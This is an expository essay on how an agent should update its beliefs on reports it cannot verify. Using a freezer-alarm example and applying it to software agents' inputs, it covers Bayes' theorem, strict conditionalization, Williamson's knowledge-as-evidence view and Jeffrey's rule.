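# How machines should update on evidence they cannot verify: settled fact or matter of degree

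## What to believe after a report that cannot be checked

Philosophers, statisticians and artificial intelligence researchers study how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives information it cannot confirm. Courts face this problem with witness testimony, and engineers face it with faulty sensors. Software agents built on language models face it whenever they retrieve a document or call an outside tool. An agent can accept the information as fact, disregard it, or adjust its beliefs partway. Philosophers and engineers disagree about which of these is right, and about what rule a partial adjustment should follow.

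An agent that runs a cold store thinks there is a 10% chance that the freezer has failed. The freezer has an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.80 if the freezer has failed and 0.20 if it has not. The agent cares most about the stock, which has spoiled with probability 0.70 if the freezer has failed and 0.05 if it has not. The alarm sounds in the middle of the night, when nobody can go and look.

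### Credence and Bayes' theorem

The agent's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians (philosophers and statisticians who treat belief as a matter of degree) hold that credences should obey the laws of probability. No credence may be negative, the credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. So an agent with credence 0.10 that the freezer has failed must have credence 0.90 that it is working.

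Before the alarm sounds, the agent divides its credence among four possibilities. It assigns 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 to a failed freezer with the alarm sounding, 0.02 to a failed freezer with the alarm silent, 0.18 to a working freezer with the alarm sounding, and 0.72 to a working freezer with the alarm silent.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing, supposing another is true. If F stands for "the freezer has failed" and A for "the alarm sounded", then P(F | A) is defined as P(F and A) / P(A). The alarm sounds in two of the four possibilities, with total probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, so P(F | A) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 4/13, or about 0.31. An agent conditions on A by adopting this number as its new credence in F once A has happened. To do this, it sets the two possibilities in which the alarm is silent to zero and scales up the other two until they sum to 1. Scaling preserves their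 ratio, so given the alarm, a working freezer is still 2.25 times as probable as a failed one.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer by a route that is often easier. The theorem takes its name from Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject came out after his death, in 1764. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the agent works with odds, meaning the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation:

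odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For the alarm, it is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Before the alarm, the odds of failure were 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 4/13.

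Once the alarm has sounded, only the ratio of its two probabilities affects how far the agent should update. A second alarm that sounded half as often in both conditions, with probabilities 0.40 and 0.10, would also have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would leave the agent at the same 4/13. Silence would affect the agent differently, lowering the credence in failure to about 0.03 with the original alarm but only to about 0.07 with the second. The starting credence matters as much as the ratio. If the agent had begun with a credence of 0.50 in failure, the original alarm would have raised it to 0.80, but from 0.01 it would have reached only about 0.04.

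### Three treatments of the alarm

The agent calculates its credence that the stock has spoiled by weighting the two spoilage rates by its credences that the freezer has failed and that it is working. If it ignores the alarm, its credence in failure stays at 0.10, and its credence in spoilage is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115. If it takes "the freezer has failed" as fact, its credence in spoilage is the rate for a failed freezer, 0.70. If it conditions on the alarm having sounded, its credence in failure is 4/13, and its credence in spoilage is 4/13 × 0.70 + 9/13 × 0.05 = 0.25.

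| Treatment of the alarm | Credence that the freezer has failed | Credence that the stock has spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| Take "the freezer has failed" as fact | 1 | 0.70 |
| Condition on the alarm having sounded | 4/13 (about 0.31) | 0.25 |

The last row assumes that the alarm is relevant to the stock only through the state of the freezer. This is reasonable in this story because the sound of the alarm doesn't warm the meat. Once the state of the freezer is known, the alarm makes no further difference to the probability of spoilage.

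We can check the arithmetic by counting cases. Out of 1,000 nights like this one, the freezer fails on 100, and the alarm sounds on 80 of those. It also sounds on 180 of the 900 nights when the freezer is fine, for a total of 260 nights with an alarm. The stock spoils on 56 of the 80 nights when the alarm is right and on 9 of the 180 when it is false, which is 65 nights, or a quarter of the 260. An agent that takes every alarm as fact would expect spoiled stock on 182 of those 260 nights, and one that ignores alarms would expect it on about 30.

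Lawyers know both of these mistakes from the courtroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of an expert who testifies that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If the probability that the defendant was the source was 0.01 before the match, it is about 0.17 afterwards. Concluding that it is 95% confuses the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match, an error called the "prosecutor's fallacy". After the freezer alarm sounds, the probability that the freezer has failed is 0.31. Someone in a hurry will make the same error and read the alarm's false alarm rate of 0.20 as a 0.80 probability of failure.

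In the cold store, an alarm triples the probability of failure and more than doubles the probability of spoiled stock, even though 9 alarms in 13 are false. A tired manager might well start ignoring the alarms because most are false, but that would resemble what the entry calls the defense attorney's fallacy. In the entry's town of 10,000 people, 500 would match by coincidence, so the defence argues that the match is worthless because it leaves the defendant with only a 1 in 500 chance of being the source. That chance is still twenty times the 1 in 10,000 that the defendant started with.

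### The report and its content

The difference between 0.70 and 0.25 comes from a choice about what to condition on. A report here means whatever the agent receives, such as an alarm, a reading, a document or the output of a tool. Its content is the claim it conveys about the world. In this case the report is the alarm, and its content is that the freezer has failed. The agent can consistently be certain that the alarm sounded and give a credence of only 0.31 to the freezer having failed, because these are different propositions.

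Writers on evidence in court routinely distinguish an event from a report of it. *Legal Probabilism* represents evidence with propositions of the form "the DNA expert asserts that the defendant's DNA matches", which can be true even when the DNA does not match. The evidence scholar David Schum used E for an event and E* for a witness's testimony that E occurred, as the blog post *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) explains.

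The philosopher Michael Rescorla points out in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that the probability of any proposition conditional on itself is 1. An agent that conditions on the content of a report must therefore become certain of that content, even if it is false. If it conditions on "the freezer has failed", it has to ignore its knowledge that the alarm sounds on one night in five when nothing is wrong.

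The distinction between what a source says and the fact that it said it matters even when the source is perfectly truthful. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die, hides the result, and truthfully tells you either that the number is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the number is 3 or 4, both statements are true, and the speaker picks one at random. Suppose you hear {1, 2, 3, 4}. Conditioning on the content gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But a roll of 1 or 2 always produces this statement, while a roll of 3 or 4 produces it only half the time. Conditioning on the fact that the speaker made the statement therefore gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2 and 1/6 each to 3 and 4, which matches the long-run frequencies.

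In *Updating Probabilities*, the computer scientists Grünwald and Halpern (2014) trace several well-known puzzles to conditioning on what a report says while ignoring how the reporter chose it. In one puzzle, two of three prisoners will die, and prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is doomed. If *a* conditions only on the named prisoner being doomed, his credence in his own death falls from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. This is absurd, since he already knew that the jailer could name somebody. If the jailer chooses at random whenever both of the others are doomed, conditioning on the fact that the jailer gave that name leaves the credence at 2/3. But if *a* knows that the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can, hearing "*c*" tells *a* that *b* will live and that he himself will die. The same true answer therefore supports different credences depending on how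 the jailer chooses whom to name.

An agent can condition on the content of a truthful report and still get the right answer exactly when the report is equally probable in every possible situation in which its content is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather infrequently. It could easily fail in the cold store. A better alarm might never sound by mistake but go off mostly during long outages and miss the short ones. An agent that heard it and reasoned only from "the freezer has failed" would put the probability of spoilage at 0.70, which would be too low because long outages are the ones that ruin the stock.

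### What the evidence is, and how far it should move belief

The case for always conditioning on the report depends on what counts as evidence, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) lists several answers. Bertrand Russell tended to identify evidence with sense data, the items of present consciousness, and W. V. Quine identified it with the stimulation of the sense organs. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a person's evidence is her current mental states. On one prominent version of Bayesianism, it is whatever she is certain of. Timothy Williamson holds that it includes only what she knows, so nothing false can be evidence.

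These views differ about what the agent's evidence is if it has become certain that the freezer has failed when the freezer is in fact fine. On the Bayesian view just mentioned, "the freezer has failed" is now part of its evidence. On Williamson's view it never was, and the agent was mistaken to become certain of it. He could accept "the alarm sounded" as evidence, provided the agent knows it.

An agent that updates on the report instead of its content must also decide where to stop, since it might be unsure whether the noise came from the alarm at all. *Adding Evidence*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes on probabilistic networks, handles such a case by adding a variable for the report itself. The agent is uncertain of "alarm" but certain of "I heard an alarm-like sound", and a likelihood ratio links the two. This extra step weakens the evidence. If the agent's microphone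 registers an alarm-like sound with probability 0.90 when the alarm is sounding and 0.10 when it is not, the likelihood ratio for a failed freezer falls from 4 to about 2.8, and the credence in failure ends at 0.24 instead of 0.31.

Rescorla gives a reason not to retreat too far toward propositions about one's own experience. Scientists and statisticians condition instead on ammeter and scale readings or on the carbon dating of a fossil, and they do so fruitfully although any of these can be wrong. He concludes that a theory of updating has to cover agents who are certain of falsehoods, and he does not think it should forbid them to condition on claims about the outside world. Strict conditionalization is the rule that an agent should condition on a proposition when it has learned that proposition, and nothing stronger, for certain.

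A separate dispute is over how far the evidence should move belief. Two agents can agree that their evidence is that the alarm sounded and still end up far apart, because they began with different credences in failure or because they disagree about how often the alarm is wrong. *Bayes’ Theorem* notes that people usually find it easier to agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data than on how probable the hypothesis was to begin with. That is true for an alarm with years of test records, but much less so for a stranger's email. Sometimes there is no clear statement of what the agent received, only a shift in how probable the failure now seems. Richard Jeffrey devised the rule named after him for cases of this kind.

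Both disputes arise for the ordinary inputs of a software agent:

- **Sensors.** A probe in the freezer reads −2 °C. The agent can be sure of the number and unsure of the temperature. Calibration data often supply the error rates, so most of the argument is over whether to work with the reading as if it were the temperature.
- **Retrieved documents.** A search returns a page stating that this model of freezer has a defective compressor. The agent is certain that the page contains the sentence. Error rates are scarce, because, as *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* observes of testimony about single events, a reference class specific enough to respect everything known about the case will have no frequency data behind it. Grünwald and Halpern add a difficulty that applies here too: to condition on a report, the agent needs some idea of what else it might have received,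 and nobody can list every page that a search could have returned.
- **Tool outputs.** A call to the building's monitoring system returns the status "failed". The value may be hours old, or it may belong to a different freezer. If the agent's program passes the word to its next step with no probability attached, it has taken the content as fact, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

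## Evidence as settled fact

An agent that takes the content of a report as fact in this way gives it probability 1, which makes it settled evidence. The rule for updating on settled evidence is strict conditionalization. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, states it with its conditions. An agent with credences P_old becomes certain of a proposition E, to which it had given a probability above zero. It does not become certain of anything logically stronger, meaning any proposition that entails E but that E does not entail. Nothing else, such as forgetting, directly changes its credences. Its new credence in any hypothesis H should then be

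P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

If E had zero probability, calculating this conditional probability would mean dividing by zero. The condition about stronger propositions stops the agent from leaving out part of what it has learned, such as how long ago the freezer failed.

Rescorla uses an example to show why only the new certainty may change the other credences directly. Someone thinks a vase is blue with probability 1/4, green with probability 1/4, and some other colour with probability 1/2. A glimpse in dim light makes her certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. The strongest proposition she is certain of is "blue or green", but conditioning on that would give blue and green a probability of 1/2 each and lose most of the information from her glimpse. Rescorla therefore adds the condition that the new certainty must cause all the other changes in credence.

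Frank Ramsey stated an early version of the rule in work published in 1931. He held that after observing a fact *p*, a person should believe *q* to the degree that she previously believed *q* given *p*. John Earman's 1992 version requires the evidence E to be the strongest proposition the agent has "learned for sure", and James Joyce's 2009 version requires E to be her only new information. All three suggest that E is true. Bas van Fraassen's 1999 version requires only that the agent give E probability 1, so E may be false. If the freezer agent becomes certain of a failure that never happened, it should still set its probability of spoiled stock to 0.70 under van Fraassen's version, but the other versions do not clearly cover this case.

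All these versions share a property called rigidity, which means that learning E does not change the probabilities conditional on E. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that this is sometimes a mistake, because learning that E is true may also change our minds about how it came to be true.

### Why probability 1 is permanent

Suppose the agent hears the alarm and conditions on its content, "the freezer has failed" (F). The agent now gives zero probability to the freezer working. Let T be whatever it learns next. All of T's probability lies in possibilities where the freezer has failed, so P(F and T) = P(T), and P(F | T) = P(F and T) / P(T) = 1. The same argument applies to everything the agent learns after that.

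This has odd effects on how the agent treats later sources. Say it sends a technician to look at the freezer. There is a 90% chance that she is careful and reports what she finds, and a 10% chance that she is careless and says "it's fine" without looking. She says it's fine. The table compares an agent that conditioned on the content of the alarm with one that conditioned on the alarm having sounded.

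| Credence after the technician says "it's fine" | Agent that conditioned on "the freezer has failed" | Agent that conditioned on "the alarm sounded" |
|---|---|---|
| The freezer has failed | 1 | 2/47 (about 0.04) |
| The stock has spoiled | 0.70 | about 0.08 |
| The technician did not look | 1 | about 0.14 |

The agent in the middle column has become certain that the technician is careless. If it sends five more technicians like her and they all say the freezer is fine, it will become certain that all six are careless. Accepting a false input once can therefore also destroy the agent's trust in the sources that could have corrected it. If the agent had been certain from the start that the technician was careful, her answer would have had probability zero, and the rule would have given no new credences. Andrey Kolmogorov's more general definition of conditional probability covers some cases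 of probability zero, and updating by it can remove a certainty, which the ordinary rule cannot do.

### Evidence as knowledge

One response is to be much stricter about what counts as evidence. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else, a view he abbreviates as E=K. He argues that evidence must consist of propositions, and that a person must know those propositions for them to be part of her evidence.

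In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson argues that evidence consists of propositions because of how we use it. We use evidence to rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. In inference to the best explanation, we look for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and in probabilistic reasoning, we condition on it. Only something that can be true or false can be inconsistent with a hypothesis or appear after the bar in P(H | E). A lawyer may call a bloodstained knife evidence, but her argument relies on a proposition about the knife, for example that the blood on it matches the victim's.

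The second part starts from the claim that evidence must be true. If evidence could be false, a true hypothesis could conflict with it, so conflict with the evidence would not rule a hypothesis out. Truth isn't enough, however, because many truths are out of a person's reach. Williamson takes knowledge to be the obvious way of having access to a truth, and he sees no reason to count only some special kind of knowledge as evidence, such as knowledge from the senses. For example, the evidence that the Holocaust happened includes all sorts of publicly available historical facts. He also rejects the view that evidence is whatever a person is certain of, because people could then manufacture evidence for a favourite theory by working themselves into certainty that they had just seen their guru perform a miracle.

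Known propositions are all true, so they can't contradict one another, and calculating the probability of a hypothesis on a person's evidence never requires conditioning on a contradiction. But known propositions can still be misleading. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman for a crime, true evidence about fingerprints and what the witnesses said may make her guilt highly probable.

### How evidence can be lost

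If evidence is what we condition on, it has probability 1, so E=K seems to face the problem of permanence too. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson keeps the probability of 1 but denies that it is permanent or amounts to absolute certainty. Someone with a credence of 1 in a proposition should accept a bet that wins her a penny if it is true and has her tortured to death if it is false, and we would accept that bet on hardly anything we know. Williamson's probabilities instead measure how strongly the evidence supports a proposition, which need not match anyone's willingness to bet.

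Dylan Dodd's 2007 paper *Why Williamson Should Be a Sceptic* (abstract on PhilArchive) argues that giving everything we know a probability of 1 leads to a fairly radical scepticism. The worry is natural if probability 1 means confidence that nothing could shake, since we would then know very little. It has less force if probability 1 only means that a proposition is part of the evidence.

To let evidence go, Williamson changes the starting point of the calculation. Strict conditionalization takes the agent's latest credences and revises them, so the only trace of old evidence is in the current numbers. Williamson instead fixes a single prior distribution P, which measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, and computes every later probability afresh:

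probability of H now = P(H | everything the agent knows now)

As long as the agent only gains knowledge, this gives the same results as strict conditionalization. When the agent loses a piece of knowledge, the condition no longer includes it, and its probability can fall below 1. Williamson concedes that the prior is vague, but he thinks other Bayesians rely on an equally vague idea of a "reasonable" prior.

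Forgetting is the simplest case. In Williamson's example, he tosses a coin, sees it land heads, and falls asleep without writing the result down. When he wakes up, he has forgotten the result, and the probability of heads on his evidence is 1/2 again. He says he has been unlucky but not irrational.

New information can also remove old evidence. In another of Williamson's examples, someone watches as one red ball and one black ball go into an empty bag. She then draws a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets red every time. With a black ball in the bag, the chance of this was 1 in 2^10,000, which is tiny but not zero. An agent that conditioned on "a black ball went in" would have to treat the draws as an extremely unlikely coincidence. A sensible person would suspect that the ball only looked black. On Williamson's account, she no longer knows that it was black, so that proposition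 stops being evidence, even though it is true in his story.

The cold store agent could use the same method by keeping a list of what it takes as evidence. If the list contains "the alarm sounded", "the freezer has failed" and "the technician said it's fine", the agent can strike out the middle item and recompute from its original prior. The credence in failure is then 2/47, the same as for the agent that never accepted the failure as fact. This works only if the agent kept "the alarm sounded" on the list. The agent also can't use the formula to decide which item to strike, because that depends on what it still knows.

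Williamson rejects Jeffrey's rule as a theory of evidence. Under the rule, experience can raise a probability without taking it to 1. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green, but how much more depends on her eyesight, the lighting and what she already knew about the cloth. Jeffrey's rule takes the new probability as an input and doesn't determine what it should be. E=K at least specifies which propositions to update on, although the agent still has to work out whether it knows a given proposition.

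### Objections to E=K

Logins (2013), in *On Williamson's Account of Propositional Evidence*, attacks the argument that evidence must be propositional, focusing on the claim that evidence is what hypotheses explain. He argues that people often don't choose between hypotheses, because a surprising piece of evidence is what first brings a single idea to mind. In a story he adapts from van Fraassen, a chevalier builds a tower whose shadow each afternoon covers the spot where he first declared his love to a maid. Years later he sees the shadow on a patch of ground, which is evidence that he made his declaration there. But the declaration alone doesn't explain why the shadow falls where it does.

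One could reply that the declaration is part of the explanation because it is why he built the tower. Logins answers that the tower's height is also part of the explanation, as is everything else in the shadow's history back to the Big Bang, and that there is no principled way to single out the declaration. This is a good objection to the claim about explanation, but it does not affect the rest of Williamson's argument, because ruling out hypotheses and conditioning still require propositions. Logins does not claim that any evidence is non-propositional.

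In 2014, Jeffrey Dunn objected that E=K contradicts itself when someone gains evidence by induction. Suppose a person sees light coming through the curtains and concludes that the sun has risen. Before seeing the light, she gave the sunrise a probability of 0.5, and a probability of 0.9 conditional on there being light. When she learns that there is light, conditionalization raises the probability of the sunrise to 0.9. But if she now knows that the sun has risen, E=K makes this part of her evidence, which raises its probability to 1.

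Williamson, in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, replies that the two probabilities belong to different moments. Inference takes time, especially for somebody who has just woken up. After she notices the light but before she concludes that the sun has risen, the probability that it has is 0.9. When she accepts that conclusion and thereby comes to know it, her evidence grows and the probability becomes 1. Dunn had anticipated such an answer and found the jump from 0.9 to 1 mysterious, since nothing new has come in from outside. Williamson answers that new evidence need not come from outside. For example, a person can see a vaguely familiar face and realize some minutes later that it was John's sister.

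He also discusses white smoke from the Sistine Chapel, which signals that the cardinals have elected a pope. Someone who sees it can come to know there is a new pope if the smoke is genuine. If a disaffected Swiss Guard had let it off, she would have held the same belief, but it would not have been knowledge. Williamson's reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the last step depend on circumstances the person may be unable to check. If the figure of 0.9 is accurate, an agent that takes this step every time will accept a falsehood one time in ten, and it may notice no difference when it does.

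### Evidence that the agent cannot recognize

On E=K, a false alarm never makes "the freezer has failed" part of the agent's evidence. In the cold store, a true alarm probably doesn't either, because most alarms there are false, and hearing one would hardly be enough for the agent to know that the freezer has failed.

Suppose a better alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if the freezer has failed and 0.001 if it has not. When it sounds for a real failure, the agent can plausibly come to know that the freezer has failed, and the view then gives failure a probability of 1 on the agent's evidence. When the alarm is false, the agent may be in the same internal state, but its evidence is different. If it knows that the alarm sounded, the probability of failure is about 0.99. If it went straight from the noise to "the freezer has failed" without forming a belief about the alarm, it knows neither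 that the freezer failed nor that the alarm sounded, so the probability is still 0.10.

Thomas Kelly raised an objection of this kind with the example of someone who has a perfect hallucination of blood on a knife. She may never think "it appears that there is blood on the knife", so on E=K she may have no evidence for her belief. Yet the belief is surely more reasonable than a whim. Williamson accepts that she lacks evidence, but explains the difference by the fact that she is using good ways of forming beliefs, which normally give her knowledge but happen to fail here. Engineers may find it useful to separate having evidence from forming beliefs well, since a well-designed agent can also act on a false alarm. But this distinction doesn't help the agent work out, at the time, which of its beliefs are evidence.

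Bernhard Salow raised a related problem in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018), which Williamson lists as dissent. Salow argues that if agents can't always tell what their evidence is, someone who wants to believe he is popular could set up an inquiry that he expects to raise his confidence whether or not he is popular. Salow thinks a rational person can't deliberately bias an inquiry in this way, so he concludes that agents must be able to tell what is and is not part of their evidence.

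An example from *Knowledge and Its Limits* shows how the bias could arise. A simple creature has two temperature detectors. One stores "it is not cold" whenever that is true, and the other does the same for "it is not hot". The creature starts by giving hot, cold and mild weather a probability of 1/3 each. In mild weather it stores both messages, and the probability of mild weather rises to 1. In hot weather it stores only "it is not cold", which leaves hot and mild at 1/2 each. In cold weather it stores only "it is not hot", which leaves cold and mild at 1/2 each. The creature never stores anything false, yet the probability of mild weather rises from 1/3 to at least 1/2 whatever the temperature. The bias exists because the creature can't search its memory and notice that a message is missing.

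Williamson argues that the creature can't exploit this. If it knew in hot weather that mild weather had a probability of only 1/2, it could work out that a message was missing and that the weather must be hot. It also shouldn't correct its prior in advance, because a prior can match the average of the later probabilities only if it rules out at least one kind of weather from the start. He adds in *E = K, but what about R?* that other theories have the same problem. People often can't tell exactly what they are introspecting, so defining evidence by introspection wouldn't make it easier to recognize.

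These replies defend the theory better than they would a monitoring system built like the creature. A person who installed such a system because he hoped for mild weather would get the result he wanted. Unlike the creature, many software agents can search their own logs, and an agent that noticed the missing message would remove the bias. Williamson would also count the choice of detectors as a fault in how the agent gathers evidence. He describes an employer who reads one group of candidates' CVs carefully and skims the rest. Everything the employer believes might be knowledge, but he has failed to look for knowledge that could count against his preference.

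### Retreating to "the alarm sounded"

The agent can avoid most of the danger of false evidence by conditioning only on "the alarm sounded". This proposition is true even on the night of a false alarm, and conditioning on it allows later evidence to lower the credence in failure, as the technician's answer did. Conditioning on it can also make the agent more suspicious of the source. In Huber's example, conditioning on "the sock appears red" raises the probability that the sock is red, but presumably also raises the probability that the lighting makes all socks look red.

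An agent that treats only "the alarm sounded" as certain needs to know how often the alarm sounds when the freezer has failed and when it has not. It wouldn't need these numbers if it started from "the freezer has failed". It also has to add propositions about reports to the possibilities it considers, a method that can be extended to imitate uncertain evidence. An agent may have practical reasons to avoid this work by treating the failure as certain, but those reasons don't make the failure more probable.

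"The alarm sounded" can be false too. If the agent conditions on it and then discovers that the noise came from a reversing lorry, strict conditionalization will still keep the probability of an alarm at 1. The agent could retreat again, to "I seemed to hear an alarm", but Williamson doubts that even this is safe. He argues that people can be wrong about their own present experience, and can certainly be wrong the next day about what they seemed to hear the night before. Evidence of this kind is also hard to share, because another agent can doubt whether the first one seemed to hear anything, whereas both can check a public fact about the alarm.

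Ramsey had already noticed that people sometimes think they perceive or remember something without being sure of it. He thought this should still give them some ground for believing it, even though no proposition has become certain.

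## Jeffrey's rule for uncertain experience

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Jeffrey quotes this remark of Ramsey's to describe cases that strict conditionalization cannot handle. He had already proposed a rule for such cases in 1965, in the "Probability Kinematics" chapter of *The Logic of Decision*.

Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. It looks green to the observer, though she admits that it could be blue or, much less probably, violet. Suppose her probabilities for green, blue and violet were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 before she looked, and are now 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Conditioning on a claim about the colour can't produce this change. If she conditioned on "it is green or blue", for example, violet would drop to zero and green and blue would remain equally probable.

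A defender of strict conditionalization would say that she must have learned something else for certain, about how the cloth looked to her. Jeffrey answers that people often have no such proposition to condition on. He borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, in which a listener is about to play a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. She knows that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a credence of about 0.5. As soon as she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the voice caused and justified this change, but she can't describe them. If somebody else wrote out the immensely long sentence describing them, she wouldn't recognize it as correct. Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in this, since people recognize faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same way.

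She is now certain of a few things, such as that the record is playing, but Jeffrey objects that conditioning on all of them would leave too much out. Rescorla's glimpse of the vase had the same problem. In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes how he and his wife came to recognize David Dinkins, the mayor of New York, on Broadway. They saw police and cameramen, the man shook their hands, and someone gave them Dinkins badges. By the end they had no doubt that it was him, but they could not have listed the sensations that convinced them. They could have stated some propositions, such as that the people in uniform were police, but these were uncertain because everyone there might have been an actor.

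The argument is weaker for software, because an agent that records the sound in the cold store does have a proposition to condition on, namely that the microphone produced exactly this recording. But the agent usually has no idea how probable that exact recording would be if the freezer had failed, and without this it can't use the proposition.

### Radical probabilism

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Bogen (2013), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, credits Jeffrey with showing how uncertain evidence can change other probabilities, which Lewis thought impossible. Jeffrey went on to hold that nothing need ever become certain, a view that philosophers call radical probabilism and that he described as "probabilities all the way down". In the preface to *Subjective Probability*, he offers all the real numbers from 0 to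 1 as a richer way of depicting a state of mind than what he calls "dogmatism".

Radical probabilism allows certainty, and Jeffrey accepts strict conditionalization when its conditions hold. But an agent that gives its evidence a probability below 1 can still revise that probability later, which it couldn't do if it treated the evidence as settled.

### The rule and its derivation

The rule applies to a set of alternatives E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which is true, and each of which had a credence above zero. Experience gives every alternative a new credence. The new credence in any proposition H should then be

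P_new(H) = P_new(E₁) × P_old(H | E₁) + … + P_new(Eₙ) × P_old(H | Eₙ)

This is an average of the old conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in the alternatives. It follows in two lines from the laws of probability and rigidity, the condition that credences conditional on each alternative stay the same:

P_new(H) = sum over i of P_new(Eᵢ) × P_new(H | Eᵢ), by the laws of probability

P_new(H) = sum over i of P_new(Eᵢ) × P_old(H | Eᵢ), by rigidity

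Jeffrey also notes the converse, that an agent's new credences fit the formula for every H only if they satisfy rigidity. Once an agent accepts rigidity and the new credences in the alternatives, the formula determines its new credence in every H. If E₁ gets probability 1, the other alternatives get 0 and their terms vanish, leaving P_new(H) = P_old(H | E₁), which is strict conditionalization.

Suppose the cold store agent hears a muffled noise it can't classify, which sets its credence in failure at 0.80. Its credence that the stock has spoiled becomes 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.57. If a phone call from the technician then lowers its credence in failure to 0.05, the same calculation puts its credence in spoilage at about 0.08.

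Conditioning on the alarm having sounded fits the formula as well: putting 4/13 and 9/13 into the rule gives 0.25, as before.

### When rigidity holds

Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, uses a test for rigidity that Schwan and Stern proposed in 2017. Roughly, rigidity holds if the experience is relevant to other propositions only through the alternatives. In Jeffrey's example, the proposition is that the actor on the record loved Vivien Leigh, Olivier's wife. Before the record plays, the listener might give this a probability of 0.95 if the actor is Olivier and 0.10 if he is Gielgud. The sound of the voice doesn't affect either number. Her credence that the actor loved Leigh falls from 0.525 to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.185 only because she now thinks he is probably Gielgud.

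Rigidity would not hold if a smell of rotting meat had raised the credence in freezer failure to 0.80. The smell is also direct evidence of spoilage, so the credence in spoilage given failure should rise above 0.70, and the rule's answer of 0.57 would be too low.

The agent could try to fix this by using four alternatives, combining the two states of the freezer with the two states of the stock. Rigidity then holds trivially, because each alternative already settles whether the stock has spoiled. But the experience would now have to supply the credence in spoilage directly, so the rule would not be needed to calculate it. Jeffrey says that to use the finest possible alternatives is to "start over from scratch". The rule is useful only when a few coarse alternatives capture everything the experience is relevant to.

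The word "rigidity" comes from mechanics, where engineers often treat rods as perfectly rigid even though every real rod bends under enough force. In *Decision*, Jeffrey compares the limits of the rigidity assumption to the load limit of a bridge. The assumption can fail when we later discover that a source was unreliable.

### Sure losses and smallest changes

One argument for the rule is that an agent that breaks it can lose money whatever happens. Suppose the agent plans to lower its credence in spoilage given failure from 0.70 to 0.60 after tonight's experience, for no reason. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it a ticket for £70, which the agent thinks is fair. The ticket pays £100 if the stock has spoiled, and the bookmaker promises to refund the price if the freezer turns out to be working. After the experience, the bookmaker buys an identical ticket from the agent for £60, which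 the agent now thinks is fair. If the freezer has failed, the agent loses £10 whether or not the stock has spoiled. If the freezer is working, both sides get their money back.

To make the loss certain, the bookmaker adds a bet on the freezer. The agent's credence in failure is 0.80, so it will accept a bet that wins it £1 if the freezer has failed and costs it £4 if the freezer is working. It now loses £9 overall if the freezer has failed and £4 if it is working. Philosophers call a set of bets like this, spread over time, a dynamic Dutch book. Trpin credits Brad Armendt (1980) with proving that agents who don't follow Jeffrey's rule are open to one, and Brian Skyrms (1987) with proving that agents who follow it are not.

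The argument assumes that the bookmaker can predict how the agent's conditional credences will change. The bookmaker cannot plan bets against an agent that changes them for an unforeseen reason, such as an unexpected smell. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) raise a more basic objection in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*. They say that if an agent could expect more accurate beliefs by giving up its protection against such bets, then on purely epistemic grounds it should do so.

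Another argument for the rule is that it changes the agent's old credences as little as the new evidence allows. A standard measure of the change is relative entropy, which is the sum, over all possibilities, of the new credence times the logarithm of the ratio of the new credence to the old one. Jeffrey's rule produces the distribution with the lowest entropy relative to the old distribution among all those that give the alternatives their new credences.

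This is because relative entropy splits into two parts. The first depends only on the old and new credences in the alternatives, which are the same for every candidate distribution. The second measures changes in the conditional credences within each alternative, and it is zero exactly when rigidity holds.

Jeffrey does not count this result as a justification of the rule. He thinks the rule was already correct wherever rigidity held, so the result mainly shows that relative entropy is a good measure of closeness. The result also assumes that the agent should stay close to its old credences, but an agent that has just smelled rotting meat has a reason to move further from them.

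### Where the 0.80 comes from

As Williamson complained, the rule takes its input as given. If someone hears the alarm, commits the prosecutor's fallacy and puts the probability of failure at 0.80, when the correct figure given the alarm's error rates is 0.25, the rule will return 0.57 for spoilage without any sign of a mistake.

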